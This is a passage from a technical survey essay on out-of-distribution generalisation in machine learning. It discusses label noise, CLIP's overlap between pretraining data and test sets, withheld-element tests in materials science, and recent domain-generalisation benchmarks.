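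Wrong labels are one cause of a negative correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW with an artificial link between region and label. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of one half and the networks memorised them all, the correlation became negative. It stayed positive when training stopped before the networks had memorised all the labels.

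A linear example shows how memorised noise can do this. Suppose the useful feature contributes +1 or −1 to a classifier's score, and the sign of the score gives the label. To fit the wrong labels, the classifier has also put a weight of 0.02 on each of 200 irrelevant features, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Together these add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the score keeps the correct sign on almost every ordinary test example. If the new environment lowers each irrelevant feature by 0.5, the score falls by 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2, and the classifier labels nearly every positive example as negative.

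More data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments, larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift.

Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution can do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which these models do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search through many possible groups will find some by chance, so the large size of some groups and the recognisable features their members shared are stronger evidence than the existence of such groups.

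### Rare inputs and absent ones

Many of these benchmarks do not test an unseen region. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+, between two kinds of shift. In a *diversity shift*, test inputs come from a region absent from the training data, while the process that produces the labels stays the same. In a *correlation shift*, the relation between a misleading cue and the label changes. The following table applies this distinction to some of the tests above.

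| Test | What changes | What training contains |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour's relation to the label | Every shape in both colours |
| Waterbirds | How often each bird has each background | All four combinations, one of them only 56 times |
| FMoW | The year | Earlier pictures from the same regions |
| iWildCam | The camera | No pictures from the test cameras |
| Camelyon17 | The hospital | No tissue from the test hospital |
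| PACS without sketches | The style | Photographs, paintings and cartoons |

In the last three tests, the training data contains no examples from the test environment, so a learner can't give them more weight. But a new camera may still produce pictures much like those from old ones, so inputs from a new source don't necessarily lie outside the region covered by the training data.

Pretraining blurs the distinction further. Most of the networks in DomainBed were pretrained on ImageNet. Yu (2024) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that pretrained weights leak information about the test environment, most clearly when that environment resembles ImageNet. Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but datasets such as PACS are too small for it, and few people would build a real system that way.

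### Had CLIP already seen the sketches?

The problem is larger for networks trained on pictures from across the web. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and can classify a new picture by choosing the best-fitting label, with no further training. It was far better than networks trained on ImageNet at recognising sketches and other drawings. However, researchers had designed those tests to be unlike ImageNet, and LAION-400M, a set of captioned pictures that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP, includes many drawings.

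In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1 per cent of the pictures in a standard sketch test had near-duplicates in the LAION training set, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. They deleted 8.3 million pictures from the training set, so that no test sketch had a closer match in the remaining data than in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8 per cent on the sketches, down from 50.2. Networks trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, would be expected to score about 14 per cent.

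Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's success. But the deletion removed training images that resembled test images, such as sketches of dogs, and left many sketches of other things. CLIP could have combined what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about dogs, so the experiment was closer to an out-of-combination shift than to the removal of a whole style.

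A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to remove the style itself. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural pictures from *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. Renditions made up at least 7.9 per cent of a deduplicated version of LAION and still made up at least 6.4 per cent of a dataset from the 2023 study. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on cleaned test sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

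| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half but did not lower accuracy on natural pictures. The ratio between the first and last rows was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing style.

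The table also suggests that accuracy suffers much more when a group is absent from the training data than when it is rare. The researchers estimate that 8 to 14 per cent of the random sample, or about 5 to 8 million pictures, were renditions. Going from almost no renditions to that many raised accuracy by 22 points, while increasing the number to 13 million added only about one more. The random sample also contained many pictures that mix the two styles, which may have helped. In another experiment, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so the models did learn something useful from the photographs.

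Even the 57 million pictures in the first row may include some drawings. The researchers set their classifier so that about 98 per cent of the pictures it called natural were natural. If that held for the full set, about a million were something else. The true score without any drawings could therefore be lower than 17.8 per cent.

High scores on older benchmarks are therefore hard to interpret. ERM reached 85.7 per cent on PACS in DomainBed, and 98.6 per cent in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), where it trained only a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model. The features are better, but sketches and cartoons like those in PACS were probably also in CLIP's pretraining data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail under a different shift. Researchers have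 responded by building harder tests for web-scale vision models, such as *LAION-C* (2025).

### New elements in materials science

In materials science, researchers can withhold an entire group of materials from training and then measure how far it lies from the rest. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* for more than 700 tasks, each of which left out one group, such as all materials that contain magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry. Their models predicted properties of crystals, mainly formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements).

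Most tasks were easy. On one database of 146,000 materials, a graph neural network explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in formation energy for 85 per cent of the withheld elements. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so for 68 per cent. The main failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues projected the models' internal representations of the materials onto a plane and measured the density of training materials around each test material. They classed a test material as outside the training region if that density was below a threshold. When they withheld magnesium compounds from training, 76 per cent of those compounds fell inside the region. When they withheld oxygen compounds, 87 per cent fell outside, and the network's predictions explained almost none of the variation among these, compared with more than 90 per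 cent among the oxygen compounds that fell inside.

Strictly, every magnesium compound is outside the training domain, because the training data contain no magnesium. The models succeed because most of them describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, which makes a magnesium compound similar to compounds of related elements. A language model that read each element's name as a separate word was not given these properties, and it performed worst on most of the withheld elements.

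The effect of more data also depended on where the test materials lay. Li and colleagues trained on materials with up to four elements and tested on those with five or more. Of the test materials, 92 per cent lay inside the training region, and errors fell steadily as the training set grew. When they withheld hydrogen compounds from training on a larger database, the average error on those compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. When they withheld fluorine compounds, longer training reduced errors only briefly before they began to rise.

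Li and colleagues conclude that many results reported as extrapolation in this field are interpolation, and that the benefits of scale may therefore be overstated. Their boundary is approximate, because projecting onto a plane can distort distances and density predicts individual errors only loosely. The hydrogen and oxygen errors were also fairly systematic. The network ranked these compounds better than its raw errors suggest, and the researchers think simple linear corrections could remove much of the bias. These corrections would need some labelled examples of the withheld element.

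### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have mostly confirmed that no specialised method reliably beats ERM, but they have found larger exceptions than DomainBed did. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods, including ERM, on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and chose all settings using the training environments. The table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, of ERM, the best specialised method for each task, and a model trained directly on the test environment.

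| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in videos from other datasets | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is fair for the second and fourth rows. But the best method in the kitchens closed 45 per cent of the gap, and a different one closed 28 per cent for the motors. It is hard to know which method to use, because the one that did best in the kitchens was the worst of all nine on the motors, below ERM.

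Pretrained models for tabular data also lose accuracy under shift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models pretrained on many tables, using three datasets with social, geographic and other shifts, and all nine did worse on the shifted data. Those pretrained on real tables were more accurate than those pretrained on synthetic ones, but their accuracy fell by about as much, so the relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data still held.

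An average over shifts can hide large differences between them. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models of physical processes on a five-by-five grid that varied the scale of the dynamics along one axis and the complexity of the starting state along the other. Changes of scale usually increased relative error the most. Many changes to the starting state alone had little effect on the error, and some reduced it.

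Further training can make CLIP lose some of the broad generalisation it gained from pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that fine-tuning the whole network made CLIP less accurate on the most unusual datasets than the original model. A method that forces features to be similar across environments did even worse. The paper's own specialised method reduced the drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

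### The case for specialised methods

Defenders of specialised methods reply that the benchmarks rarely contain the problem these methods were designed to solve. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on a misleading cue. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (the strong positive correlation between models' accuracy inside and outside the training domain) disappears. Most of the leading datasets the paper audits still show it, so they are poor tests of whether a method avoids such cues.

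On the coloured digits, for example, a network that uses only shape can reach 75 per cent accuracy, while one that uses only colour is right as often as colour matches the label. If colour matches 80 per cent of the time in the test environment, the colour network scores higher, and the benchmark appears to show that ignoring colour is a mistake. The shape network can score higher only if colour matches less than 75 per cent of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

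I find this a convincing objection to reading DomainBed as proof that misleading cues are harmless, but it doesn't show that specialised methods would win on better tests. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that these methods do best when the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly, as in Waterbirds, and may fail when it is subtle and spread over many features, as in much of DomainBed. Even on coloured digits, IRM beat ERM in its tests by only 3 points with 500 training examples and 1 point with 2,000.

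The largest gains come from methods that use extra information. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, labels for each bird's background raised worst-cell accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 20 points. Such labels also made it possible to classify withheld combinations. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead used a small number of unlabelled test inputs, and improved on ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on a dataset of faces. These comparisons are uneven because ERM doesn't use the extra information, but a hospital installing a model could often supply some unlabelled images of its own.

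Evidence is mixed on whether specialised techniques help strong pretrained networks. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average score 8.4 points above the original CLIP's 62.5 per cent on five standard datasets, and concludes that specialised techniques remain essential. However, the original CLIP was not trained on those tasks, so part of the gain may come from training on them by any method. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compared methods with training only a linear classifier on the pretrained features. On the strongest networks, the advantage of several leading methods over the linear classifier shrank to almost nothing or became negative, although the paper's own method still did clearly better.

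Training on varied examples of misleading cues may help where a special training objective does not. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two small vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures) on many kinds of misleading cue and tested them on others. As the share of examples with misleading cues in the training set grew, accuracy on the new kinds rose but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. A developer who chose among these models only by accuracy on ordinary pictures would have rejected the more robust ones.
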